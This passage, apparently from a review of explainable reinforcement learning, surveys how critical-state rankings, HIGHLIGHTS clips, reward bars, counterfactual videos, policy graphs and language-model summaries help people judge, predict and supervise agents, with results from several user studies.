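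Kumar and colleagues express the idea as a limit on the fraction of a run that any policy spends in critical states. In their theoretical comparison of training methods, the limit is $1/H$, or about one critical step per run. It applies even to a policy that paces back and forth in the doorway, so it is stricter than a claim about a trained policy's usual runs. They argue from examples that many practical tasks have few critical states, but they didn't measure how many.

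Irreversible steps, such as pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban, also support the claim that a few decisions determine the outcome, if those steps are possible in only a few places. Single-decision scores are more reliable for irreversible mistakes, because no later choice can make up for them. On a path along a cliff, however, an irreversible mistake is possible at every step, and Kumar and colleagues treat every state in such a task as critical.

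Decisions in forgiving states can still matter as a group, because an agent that moved at random through the wide space might never reach the doorway. The agent can use any one of its many chances to turn towards the door.

Tasks that require steady effort are evidence against the claim that a few decisions carry the outcome. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent can collect or skip a treasure at each of four steps, and every choice is worth the same. In a similar task with 1,000 treasures, the ten highest-ranked decisions would account for 1% of the return. Balancing also requires corrections throughout a run. In CartPole, for example, the policy had to make its own choice at most steps when the default was random.

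### Time steps, default actions and outcomes

The number of critical decisions also depends on how finely the designer divides time. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that, when the state changes smoothly,

$$Q^{\pi}_{\delta t}(s,a) = V^{\pi}_{\delta t}(s) + O(\delta t),$$

where $\delta t$ is the length of a time step. An action that lasts half as long has about half the effect. If a Pong agent chose its action 60 times a second instead of 15, the gaps between its Q-values would shrink to roughly a quarter. With a fixed threshold, an investigator would find fewer critical states, and with sufficiently short steps none at all, although the game had not changed.

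*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a remedy from earlier work, which is to divide each advantage by the length of the time step so that it measures loss per second instead of loss per decision. This makes scores comparable between step lengths, but a critical phase still contains more steps when the steps are shorter. Taking one second to pass through a doorway involves 15 decisions at one rate and 60 at the other. The smoothness condition excludes actions with an instant effect, such as pressing a button that launches a missile, and those can remain critical however short the steps are.

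Random defaults complicate the comparison further. A paddle that moves up or down at random changes direction more often when the time steps are shorter, so more of its movements cancel out. After one second, it is typically half as far from its starting point at 60 decisions a second as at 15, so a second of random play disturbs the game less at the higher rate. An investigator can avoid this by drawing one random action and holding it for a fixed time.

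Li and colleagues show how much the default matters in a small maze where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The best run takes 13 steps. When the default was to act randomly, nearly every step received similar credit. Steps after the door opened received somewhat less, because even a random agent may then reach the goal by chance. They then used a default that heads for the goal by the shortest path but ignores walls. The steps after the door received almost no credit, since the default would have taken them too. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the movements in the first room that the default would have got wrong.

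Li and colleagues also allow the policy itself to be the default, and they used this version for training. It measures whether an action turned out better than what the policy usually does. As with the advantage, this gives every decision of a deterministic policy zero credit.

Limiting the alternatives has a similar effect. Ciftci and colleagues allowed disturbances of up to 0.2 in each direction for the hammering task and 0.005 for the other three simulated tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1. Larger disturbances would generally make more states critical, because the robot would be less able to recover.

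Which decisions appear critical can depend on how the outcome is defined. If the outcome in Pong is the final margin, every point counts equally, so an investigator will find critical decisions in every rally. An agent that wins 21 to 6 has earned its return through many separate rallies. If the outcome is only whether the agent wins, losing any one of those points would almost certainly have made no difference, so no single decision appears critical. At 20 to 20, one missed ball decides the game, so an investigator who looks only at wins will find critical decisions mainly in close games.

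## Showing people clips of critical moments

A ranking of decisions is a list of numbers, so someone has to turn its top entries into pictures or video to show people what happened. Amir and Amir compare such videos to the highlight videos that sports scouts use to judge players, except that a policy's video should also include its failures. Their 2018 algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, is still a standard baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

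### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS runs the policy in a simulator and scores each state as it comes up by the range of its Q-values. It keeps a list of states with a fixed maximum size. Until the list is full, it adds every new state. After that, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one on the list if its own score is higher. After the last game, the list holds high-scoring moments from all the games.

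A single image rarely makes sense on its own, so the algorithm saves the steps around each state as a clip. When a state enters the list, the game continues for a few more steps before the algorithm cuts the clip, so the viewer sees both what led up to the decision and what followed it. A minimum gap then stops the next clip from overlapping with this one. Amir and Amir used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
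|---|---|
| Games simulated | 50 |
| Clips in the summary | 5 |
| Steps in each clip | 40 |
| Steps shown after the important state | 10 |
| Steps before another state can enter | 50 |

Each clip shows 29 steps before the important state, the state itself and 10 steps after it. A well-played game of Pac-Man lasts about 2,000 moves, so 50 such games contain about 100,000 decisions, and the viewer sees 200 of them.

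Because the algorithm works through the games one step at a time, it only has to store the current clips and the last 40 steps, and it can run while the agent is still training. For the same reason, it can't look ahead. Suppose a chase reaches a score of 6, which is enough to enter the list, and peaks at 9 twenty steps later. The algorithm skips the peak because it falls within the gap, and the clip ends ten steps before the peak.

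### Keeping near copies out of the summary

The highest-scoring states may all be alike. In Pac-Man, a viewer who saw five clips of narrow escapes from ghosts would learn little about how the agent collects food. Amir and Amir therefore made a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary rather than with the lowest-scoring one. The new state replaces the similar one only if it has a higher score.

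Suppose a summary has three clips, two of ghost chases that score 9 and 8 and one of a power pill (which lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while) that scores 4. The next game contains another chase, which scores 7. The plain version would replace the power pill clip with the new chase. The diverse version compares the new chase with one of the two already in the summary, finds that the new one scores lower, and leaves the summary unchanged.

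This protects existing variety but doesn't create it. Both chases stay, however similar they are. A new kind of scene with a score of 5 would be left out if its nearest neighbour were a chase, even though it scores higher than the power pill. The method also needs a way to measure how similar two states are, which is simple when a state is a short list of numbers and harder when it is an image.

### Choosing the better of two Pac-Man agents

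Amir and Amir trained three agents. The one trained for 200 games scored 2,262 points on average, the one trained for 400 scored 2,732, and the one trained for 2,000 scored 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct choice.

The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two baselines. One showed clips from the start of the agent's play, which is what people would see if they watched until they ran out of time. The other showed clips from random points. The second experiment, with 48 participants, compared both versions of HIGHLIGHTS with random clips.

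Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and an odds ratio of 2 means that a summary doubles those odds. The last column below converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that half of the choices would be right with the baseline. The real baselines differed, so these percentages are only illustrative.

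| Summary | Baseline | Odds ratio | Correct choices if the baseline gives 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS, first experiment | First clips | 12.09 | 92% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, first experiment | Random clips | 2.38 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, second experiment | Random clips | 3.06 | 75% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, second experiment | Random clips | 5.15 | 84% |

The largest ratio is the least impressive because it comes from a comparison with the first clips, which were misleading. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game, and that participants who saw only its opening mistook this for poor play. Random clips are a harder baseline because they show situations roughly as often as the agent meets them, which gives a fair picture of ordinary play. By the convention that Amir and Amir follow, 2.38 is a small effect, 3.06 a medium one and 5.15 a large one.

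In the first experiment, the advantage over random clips was significant only when participants compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Participants found the two weaker agents hard to tell apart with any summary, and could tell the weakest from the best even with random clips. In the second experiment, the advantage held for all three pairs.

The diverse version clearly beat the plain one only when participants compared the two weaker agents, where it raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2. Participants often explained this choice by citing a clip of the weakest agent getting caught or of the other agent eating ghosts, so a single event could decide their answer. Such clips helped them choose correctly here, but a good agent also gets caught sometimes, and a summary that included that clip could mislead people just as easily. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries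 should also tell viewers how likely each situation is.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the first experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips when comparing the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but they were no more confident. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS tripled the odds of a correct choice, but confidence did not differ significantly. Amir and Amir plausibly suggest that viewers may think they have seen enough because they don't know what a short summary has left out.

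### Three errors that a viewer can spot

Huang and colleagues had a different use in mind. They wanted to help people decide whether to use a policy at all and, if they did, when to take control from it. A person who knows the task can compare the policy's critical states with their own idea of what is critical, and may find three kinds of error:

- A critical state may be missing, like the red lights in the earlier example.
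- A state may be on the list without being critical. A car might treat slowing down as urgent although the vehicle in front is far away.
- The state may be critical but the action wrong.

Someone who finds no obvious error can still use the list while supervising the policy. When a situation seems critical, they can let the policy act if they have seen it handle a similar one well, but they should take over if the situation resembles nothing on the list.

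Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each error in Pong. They made the lists of critical states by hand so that each contained at most one error. Five groups saw different lists, and a sixth learned only that the policy wins 95% of its games. Participants rated their trust and said whether they would take control in each of six situations. Each group had only about 12 of the 72 participants.

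Only the wrong action clearly lowered trust. Participants who saw it gave significantly worse ratings than those who saw a correct list on all three questions, which asked whether they trusted the robot, would use it and thought it needed their help. They were also more inclined to take control, even in a situation that was only slightly critical. A false critical state or a missing one didn't significantly lower the ratings. Participants whose list had one of these errors tended to take control somewhat more often, but in groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

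The correct list didn't reassure people as much as it should have. Almost half of those who saw it still said they would take control in a critical situation, although they had just seen the policy act correctly in a similar one. They may have wanted to be in charge when something was at stake, however well the policy was likely to do.

### When to take control of a car

The second study used real policies. Huang and colleagues trained two networks to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The two policies crashed at similar rates overall, once every 700 steps for the better one and once every 640 for the worse. (Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake.) But the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one had learned to handle.

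To choose what to show, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each policy and kept the most critical tenth. They grouped these 1,000 states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. The grouping method, k-means++, places ten centres among the states, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats the last two steps. The researchers measured the distance between states using the output of the network's last hidden layer, so two states counted as similar if the network processed them similarly.

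Clustering ensures variety more reliably than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV because each group gets exactly one picture. But this gives a group of three unusual states as much space in the summary as a group of three hundred.

The study had 60 participants in three groups. One group saw the ten critical states of each policy, another saw how the policies acted in random states, and the third watched each policy drive for one minute. All participants then rated the two policies and said how likely they were to take control in nine new situations, seven of them critical.

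Participants who had seen the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly on the questions about overall trust. The only clear difference in the ratings was that people agreed more with the better policy's choice of critical states. As with the Pac-Man agents, people's decisions were more informative than what they said about their own judgement.

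This is good evidence that seeing critical states helps people tell a better policy from a worse one with almost the same crash rate, but weaker evidence that they know when to take control. The main test combined all seven critical situations, so people could have intervened more often with the worse policy because they generally distrusted it, rather than because they understood where it fails. People who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, and greater trust in the worse policy is not obviously good.

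Huang and colleagues also ask what to do with a policy that performs well but has a strange list of critical states. They suspect that such a policy has not really learned the task and will fail in situations unlike those it was trained on, but they did not test this.

### Choosing examples by how a viewer would generalise

Viewers can sometimes learn more about a policy from a moment with lower stakes than from one with the highest. If the car ahead brakes hard, a cautious driver and an aggressive one will both brake, so a clip of this shows only that the policy is competent. If the policy's car has to merge next to another vehicle and could go in front or behind, the choice shows the policy's driving style, even when both options are safe.

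Another line of work therefore starts from the viewer. In Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, the researchers assume that people watch a robot's behaviour and work out what it is trying to achieve. This is known as inverse reinforcement learning, because it goes from actions back to rewards. Let $\theta$ be a possible set of weights that the robot gives to goals such as speed and distance from other cars. After seeing examples $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, the imagined viewer's belief is

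$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta).$$

The first factor is the viewer's belief before seeing anything, and the others measure how well each example fits the weights. The method repeatedly adds the example that most increases the viewer's belief in the true weights.

A perfect reasoner would need only one example in the driving task, because every other candidate set of weights would produce a slightly different route. Real people can't detect such small differences. In the version that worked best, the imagined viewer rules out a set of weights only if its best route is visibly far from the one shown.

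The researchers tested these models with 191 people. After watching the examples, participants picked the car's route from four options in each of six new traffic situations. Examples chosen with the best model led to significantly better answers than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner, but not significantly better answers than eight examples from random situations.

A short summary that shows only one side of a policy's behaviour can leave viewers worse informed than no summary. People who saw the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, assumed that it always merged in front. In situations where it would do the opposite, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers made sure that the examples covered every type of manoeuvre, the model's selection did beat random examples, though the difference was barely significant ($p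 = 0.049$, without a correction for the number of tests). The number of examples made no noticeable difference.

### Which model fits real viewers

People may also predict behaviour from similar examples, without thinking about goals. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared two models of the viewer. In one, the viewer infers the agent's rewards and then plans as the agent would. In the other, based on imitation learning, the viewer finds the most similar example and expects the same action.

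When the method models the viewer as inferring rewards, it looks for a small set of short runs that rules out as many wrong reward functions as possible. When it models the viewer as imitating the policy, it adds one state at a time to the summary, always choosing the one that leaves the viewer with the fewest wrong predictions about the states not shown.

Lage and colleagues tested both kinds of summary on simulated viewers and then on 147 people. In one task, the policy chose among four treatments for a patient based on six blood measurements, with the disease and drugs disguised. In the other, it moved across a grid of coloured tiles. Each person saw one summary and predicted the policy's action in nine new states.

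| Viewer and summary | Treatment task | Grid task |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated viewer, matching summary | 67–78% correct | 78–100% correct |
| Simulated viewer, summary made for the other model | 33% | 11–22% |
| People, summary made for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| People, summary made for inferring rewards | 33% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% |

The wrong kind of summary was sometimes worse than useless for simulated viewers, but for people the kind of summary mattered only in the treatment task, where the imitation summary suited them better. In that task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, such as looking for the patient with the most similar blood levels, and only one described inferring a goal. The imitation summary's greater variety may also have helped, since it showed states from 12 separate patients while the other summary showed four runs of three states.

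In the grid task, 27% of participants described inferring rewards and 15% described imitation, while the other participants' descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who inferred rewards predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who imitated. But those who inferred rewards did no better with the summary designed for them than with the other one. Some people also used information that the policy ignored. They thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said its actions depended on tile colour.

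Lage and colleagues suggest that people imitate when a task is unfamiliar and infer goals when it is easier to picture. A later study of two grid tasks, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), fits this idea. It asked 25 participants to explain their predictions in writing. Fifteen mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and only two mostly imitated earlier examples. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted best, but the study is too small to show whether this reasoning improved their predictions or whether stronger participants were more likely to use it.

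### Updating the examples as the viewer learns

A fixed model of the viewer can also be wrong about a particular person. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chose examples by considering what viewers were likely to believe at each stage. This improved viewers' predictions on difficult tests but worsened their predictions on easy ones.

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) suspect that such lessons move on too quickly. Their method tests viewers as they learn and uses the answers to choose what to show next. Suppose a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. The viewer can conclude that the robot's penalty for mud is at least as large as its penalty for two steps, but not how much larger. If the viewer then predicts that the robot would also take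 a four-step detour, the next example can show it driving through the mud instead.

The method represents the viewer's possible beliefs as many sets of reward weights. Examples and test answers make some sets more likely and others less likely. In a study with 206 participants, people predicted the robot's routes in new situations. Those who received tests, corrections and extra examples lost 43% less reward through wrong predictions than those who saw only examples chosen in advance. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks. Both groups rated their own understanding about equally, so the ratings did not reflect the improvement.

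A summary of critical states makes no such adjustment. Its ranking depends only on the policy, so two viewers with opposite misconceptions see the same clips. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes choosing a summary's states based on what the viewer currently believes about the agent's rewards. These methods need more than a list of Q-values, because they have to assume something about how people reason. Most also assume that the viewer already knows which features the reward depends on.

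### Picking an agent, stepping in and predicting its actions

Participants in these trials had quite different tasks. To choose the better Pac-Man agent, a viewer only needs to notice that one eats ghosts and the other gets caught. The viewer doesn't need to know which way either agent would turn at the next junction, and Amir and Amir say that future studies should test whether people can predict an agent's actions. To decide when to take control of a car, a viewer has to judge where the policy is likely to fail, but doesn't have to predict what it would do there. Somebody who takes over in every dangerous situation might keep the car safe without understanding the policy.

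Clips of critical moments may be particularly poor at helping people predict an agent's behaviour. When a ghost is one step away and only one corridor is free, most people can guess what a good agent will do without having seen it play. An agent's habits show more clearly in states where several moves are equally good, which HIGHLIGHTS leaves out. This is a guess, because none of the studies in which people predicted behaviour compared summaries based on the viewer with summaries based on importance.

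Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should match the test to the purpose of the explanation. They distinguish four tasks: predicting the agent's next action, naming its overall goal, naming its next sub-goal, and working out what change in the situation would make it act differently. Predicting the next action is easy to test, but it reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal.

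A later experiment confirms that these abilities can come apart. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to identify the goal:

| Explanation | Correct goals |
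|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Knowing the agent's next action barely helped people identify its goal. The description of future rewards did better, mainly because only one goal involved negative rewards, which made that goal easy to identify. People's confidence was again an unreliable sign of whether they were right. More confident answers were more often right with the video, but more often wrong with the description of the next action. Towers and colleagues did not test HIGHLIGHTS, so the experiment doesn't show whether critical moments would reveal a goal better than the video did.

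In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to Pac-Man agents controlled by deep neural networks. They asked people to describe each agent's strategy and to choose the better of two agents. Participants did better on both tasks with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with random clips. People can therefore learn from critical moments something about how an agent plays, as well as how good it is. But viewers can describe a strategy without explaining why the agent chose one move over another, and the clips alone don't contain that reason.

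## Adding comparisons, reasons and words to the clips

Clips of critical moments leave out the agent's reasons, and they can make two different agents look alike. If two good Pac-Man agents both rank narrow escapes as their most important moments, and both escape, their summaries will look much the same even if the agents play differently the rest of the time. Several research groups have therefore added information to the clips or replaced them with a graph or a written description.

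### Saliency maps laid over the clips

In the trial where HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips beat random ones, Huber and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps add anything. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share of that value among the neurons that fed into it. At the end, every pixel $j$ of the input has a share $R_j$, and the shares add up to the Q-value:

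$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j R_j.$$

The videos showed the pixels with large shares in green.

The researchers also changed the HIGHLIGHTS score to the gap between the best and the second-best Q-value. The Atari version of Pac-Man has nine actions, and some of them, such as "left" and "up-left", often do the same thing. Two of the three agents clearly neglected certain actions, so their lowest Q-values could be arbitrary. But when "left" and "up-left" both save Pac-Man and the Q-values are accurate, the new score is zero, even if the other seven actions are fatal.

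The 133 participants watched three agents. One had learned from the ordinary game score, one only from eating power pills, and one from the game score with an extra penalty for getting caught. Participants picked up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and then chose the better player from each pair of agents. Each person saw one of four kinds of video:

| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for picking the right objects | Correct choices of the better agent |
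|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Better clips significantly raised the object score with or without maps, but they significantly raised the share of correct choices only without maps. Adding maps didn't significantly improve performance on either task. With random clips, the object score was half as high with maps as without, but the researchers tested only for improvements, so their results don't show whether this drop was due to chance.

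The maps may have helped participants describe the agents' strategies. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps scored 2.13 for their written descriptions, compared with 1.50 without maps, mainly because more of them noticed that the agents responded to Pac-Man's immediate surroundings. This difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.088$). Most participants who saw the maps didn't mention them when they explained their answers.

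### Showing which rewards the agent expects

A green patch around a ghost doesn't tell a layperson what the agent hopes to gain or avoid there. Reward decomposition addresses this by splitting the Q-value into kinds of reward. A designer divides the reward into components, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and the agent learns a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each component $c$. It then chooses the action with the highest total:

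$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose a car's estimated rewards are 3 points for speed and 4 for lane position if it stays where it is, and 1 and 8 if it moves right. The totals are 7 and 9, so it moves right. A bar chart of the four numbers shows that the car gives up some speed for a better lane. The agent uses these numbers to choose its action, so the chart accurately shows the basis for the choice, although the estimates may be wrong. However, the designer has to split the reward before training. If a finished network learned only the totals, an investigator could estimate the components afterwards, but the network would not have used them to choose its actions.

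In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues tested such bars on a simulated highway with 127 participants and in Pac-Man with 159. Participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without the bars. For each pair of reward types, they then judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it gave both equal priority.

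The bars helped in both games. On the highway, people who saw bars did significantly better than those who saw only clips, however the researchers had chosen the moments ($p$ between 0.014 and 0.018), and the evidence was stronger in Pac-Man ($p < 0.001$). The choice of moments mattered less. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips in Pac-Man ($p = 0.002$) but not on the highway, and once bars were added, critical moments were not significantly better than random ones in either game.

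This result counts against the idea that a few critical decisions explain a policy, since random moments did about as well once people could see the expected rewards. However, the task suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to say which reward the agent preferred, and the bars show the size of each expected reward. In Pac-Man, the researchers had also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. The groups also differed in that those with bars saw still images and the others saw video.

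Showing critical moments may have helped people judge an agent's preferences when these were nearly equal. One highway agent earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. Of the people who saw bars for critical moments, 55% judged this preference correctly, compared with 44% for bars at random moments, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% for random clips. The margins of error for the first two groups overlap widely. In a similar case in Pac-Man, the best group got only 31% right, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

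### Showing the road not taken

Reward bars show what an agent expects from an action, but not what the action leads to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, which shows the outcomes of two actions in one video. At each state of a run, the program makes the agent take its second-best action, lets the policy continue for seven steps, and then returns to the original state. The video shows the car on its real path and a red rectangle moving along the path the car would have followed after the second-best action.

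A summary needs only a few such videos, so the program ranks the states by how far apart the two futures end up:

$$I(s_t) = \left|V(s_{t+k}) - V(s'_{t+k})\right|.$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps, $s_{t+k}$ is the state the agent actually reached, $s'_{t+k}$ is the one it reached after the forced action, and $V$ is the agent's estimate of a state's value.

Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing states by the gap between Q-values, but this failed. On the highway, an agent forced off its course in a state with a large gap steered back, so the two paths looked almost the same. A state with a large gap can therefore be a poor illustration of what was at stake. The researchers note that this depends on the task, because some mistakes can't be undone, and they suggest forcing several actions in a row.

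They ran two trials in which people judged which of two rewards each of three highway agents prioritized. In the first, each of the 115 participants saw one kind of explanation for all three agents. In the second, each of the 49 participants saw a different kind for each agent.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first trial | Correct answers, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Summary clips only | 31% | not tested |
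| Videos of both futures | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% |

In both trials, videos and bars together were significantly better than either alone, and the difference between videos and bars was not significant. The combination was always shown last in the second trial, so practice could have helped. The first trial did not have this problem, and its figures were nearly the same.

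Why the combination worked is less clear. According to the researchers, the group that saw only bars saw them for the chosen action, while the combined version showed bars for both the chosen action and the alternative. Some of the gain may therefore come from comparing two sets of bars, with or without the video. A group that saw both sets of bars and no video would have shown whether it does.

Participants didn't prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the second trial, 57% ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, and one participant called the combination too confusing. In the first trial, the group that saw only summary clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating and the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

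The researchers also repeated the study with states chosen at random from the agents' runs. When those states were informative, all three kinds of explanation were useful, with no significant difference between them. When the states were uninformative, only the combination did better than chance. The choice of states therefore still mattered, even with an explanation attached.

### Showing where two policies disagree

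COViz grew out of an earlier method for comparing two agents. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) run both agents' policies through the same game. One policy, the leader, makes the moves, and the program checks at every state which action the other would choose. Where the two choices differ, the second policy takes over for five or ten steps while the program records its path. The program then returns to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues. Afterwards the policies swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

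Two competent agents often disagree, so the program has to rank their disagreements. It does this by comparing the states the agents reach at the end of their separate paths. It puts both agents' Q-values on a scale from 0 to 1, adds the two agents' valuations of each final state, and takes the difference between the two totals. Comparing values at the moment of disagreement can mislead, because two drivers may each think the other's choice is poor but pass the same slow car on different sides and end up in the same place.

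For example, if the agents value the leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other's at 0.3 and 0.4, the score is $1.7 - 0.7 = 1.0$, which is high because both agents prefer the leader's final state. If each agent values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4, the totals are equal and the score is zero. The ranking therefore favours disagreements in which one agent made a mistake, and can miss those that come from different goals.

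The first trial used Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The best of three agents scored about 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored 55,000 and 50,000. For each pair, 74 participants chose the better agent after watching either disagreement summaries or a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. The disagreement group did significantly better on all three pairs, including the pair with nearly equal scores ($p = 0.018$). Many people in the HIGHLIGHTS group misjudged the best agent, and some called it indecisive. Amitai and Amir attribute this to a single clip in which the frog hops back and forth between logs.

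The disagreement summaries also showed both agents on screen at once, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS group watched two separate videos, so the trial can't distinguish the effect of choosing disagreements from the effect of seeing two agents handle the same situation. A fairer baseline would have shown both agents handling one agent's critical moments.

In a second trial, 45 people answered questions about how highway agents with different goals differed, such as which one gave more priority to keeping its distance. Disagreement summaries did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS summaries for one of two pairs of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to contain only clips from the bottom lane. For the other pair, disagreement summaries did worse on one question, though not significantly. This may be partly because the scoring rule favors mistakes over differences in preference.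 Neither trial found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction.

A second policy can also help rank the decisions of the first. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) calls a state important if switching permanently to a baseline policy there would greatly change the later reward. Because the baseline keeps control, the original policy can't compensate for the switch as it can for a single forced action. Lee demonstrated the method in a small grid world and in Blackjack.

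### A graph of what the agent does

Even a good set of clips leaves out most of what an agent does. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) try to show the whole policy in one diagram. In their method, CAPS, each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow shows an action and how likely it is to lead from one group to another.

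CAPS begins with up to 500 recorded steps. To find groups among them, it adds artificial data points spread evenly over the range of possible values, and trains a decision tree to tell the real points from the artificial ones. Branches that contain mostly real points become groups. Cutting the tree at different heights gives coarser or finer groups $C$, and CAPS picks the height that minimises

$$E(C) + \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{H}(c) + \lambda |C|.$$

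The term $E(C)$ measures how badly the graph predicts the values of the groups, and $\mathcal{H}(c)$ is the entropy of the agent's actions within group $c$. The last term penalises large graphs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The labels come from simple statements that a user writes beforehand, such as "moving left slowly". CAPS attaches a statement to a group if the statement is true of enough of the group's states. In MountainCar, the task of driving out of a valley, one node is labeled "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly". The graph shows that the agent never accelerates there, needs about 47 more steps to reach the goal and has no risk of failing.

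CAPS outlines critical groups in red. For policies with action probabilities, it treats the tenth of the groups with the lowest average entropy as critical, so this cutoff determines how many are outlined. Some of them may not be critical, because a policy may also act predictably where its choice of action doesn't matter.

According to the paper's abstract, people interpreted policies correctly 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% with the next best method, but the detailed results give different figures. In the trial, 163 online workers each saw one still frame from MountainCar and had to find the matching node in a graph, then name the agent's next action.

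| Graph | Participants | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | not asked | 3% | not applicable |
| Earlier method by Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Earlier method by Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

By the strictest count, the difference is still large, at 70% against 16%, but neither of the rival graphs had written labels. Someone who sees a car at the bottom of the valley can easily find a node that reads "At the bottom", but will struggle to find that node without the label. The trial is good evidence that labels make a graph easier to read.

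This result is weaker evidence that people understood the policy. Before the second question, the workers learned the correct node, whose outgoing arrows are labelled with the agent's actions. They could read the answer off the graph without knowing why the car first rolls backwards. The trial also didn't compare graphs with and without red outlines, so it doesn't show whether marking critical states helped.

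In a second study, Liu and colleagues let students ask what would happen if the agent started somewhere else or acted differently, and asked how confident they felt before and after. The abstract reports greater confidence among at least 68.2% of users. But in the results tables, confidence rose for 47.7% of participants and fell for 18.2% in MountainCar, and rose for 29.4% and fell for 19.6% in a grid world. The study had no comparison group.

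### Summaries written by a language model

CAPS still needs a person to write the statements. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) has a language model write the whole summary. A simple program turns each observation and action into text, such as "turn left" or a note that a key lies ahead. The researchers collect these notes from 50 games, add the reward so far, and ask GPT-4 Turbo to describe the agent's habits, strengths and weaknesses.

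The resulting summary can describe a pattern that a viewer would otherwise have to piece together from many clips. For example, one agent had to find a key and unlock a door in a small maze, and it could see only a 3-by-3 area. According to the summary, it walked forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, like someone following the right-hand wall. This is a general habit rather than a critical decision, and the method does not rank decisions.

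In the trial, 192 people watched a two-minute video of an agent from this maze, then read its text summary and watched its HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. They rated the text higher than the clips on all eight questions, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% preferred it for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

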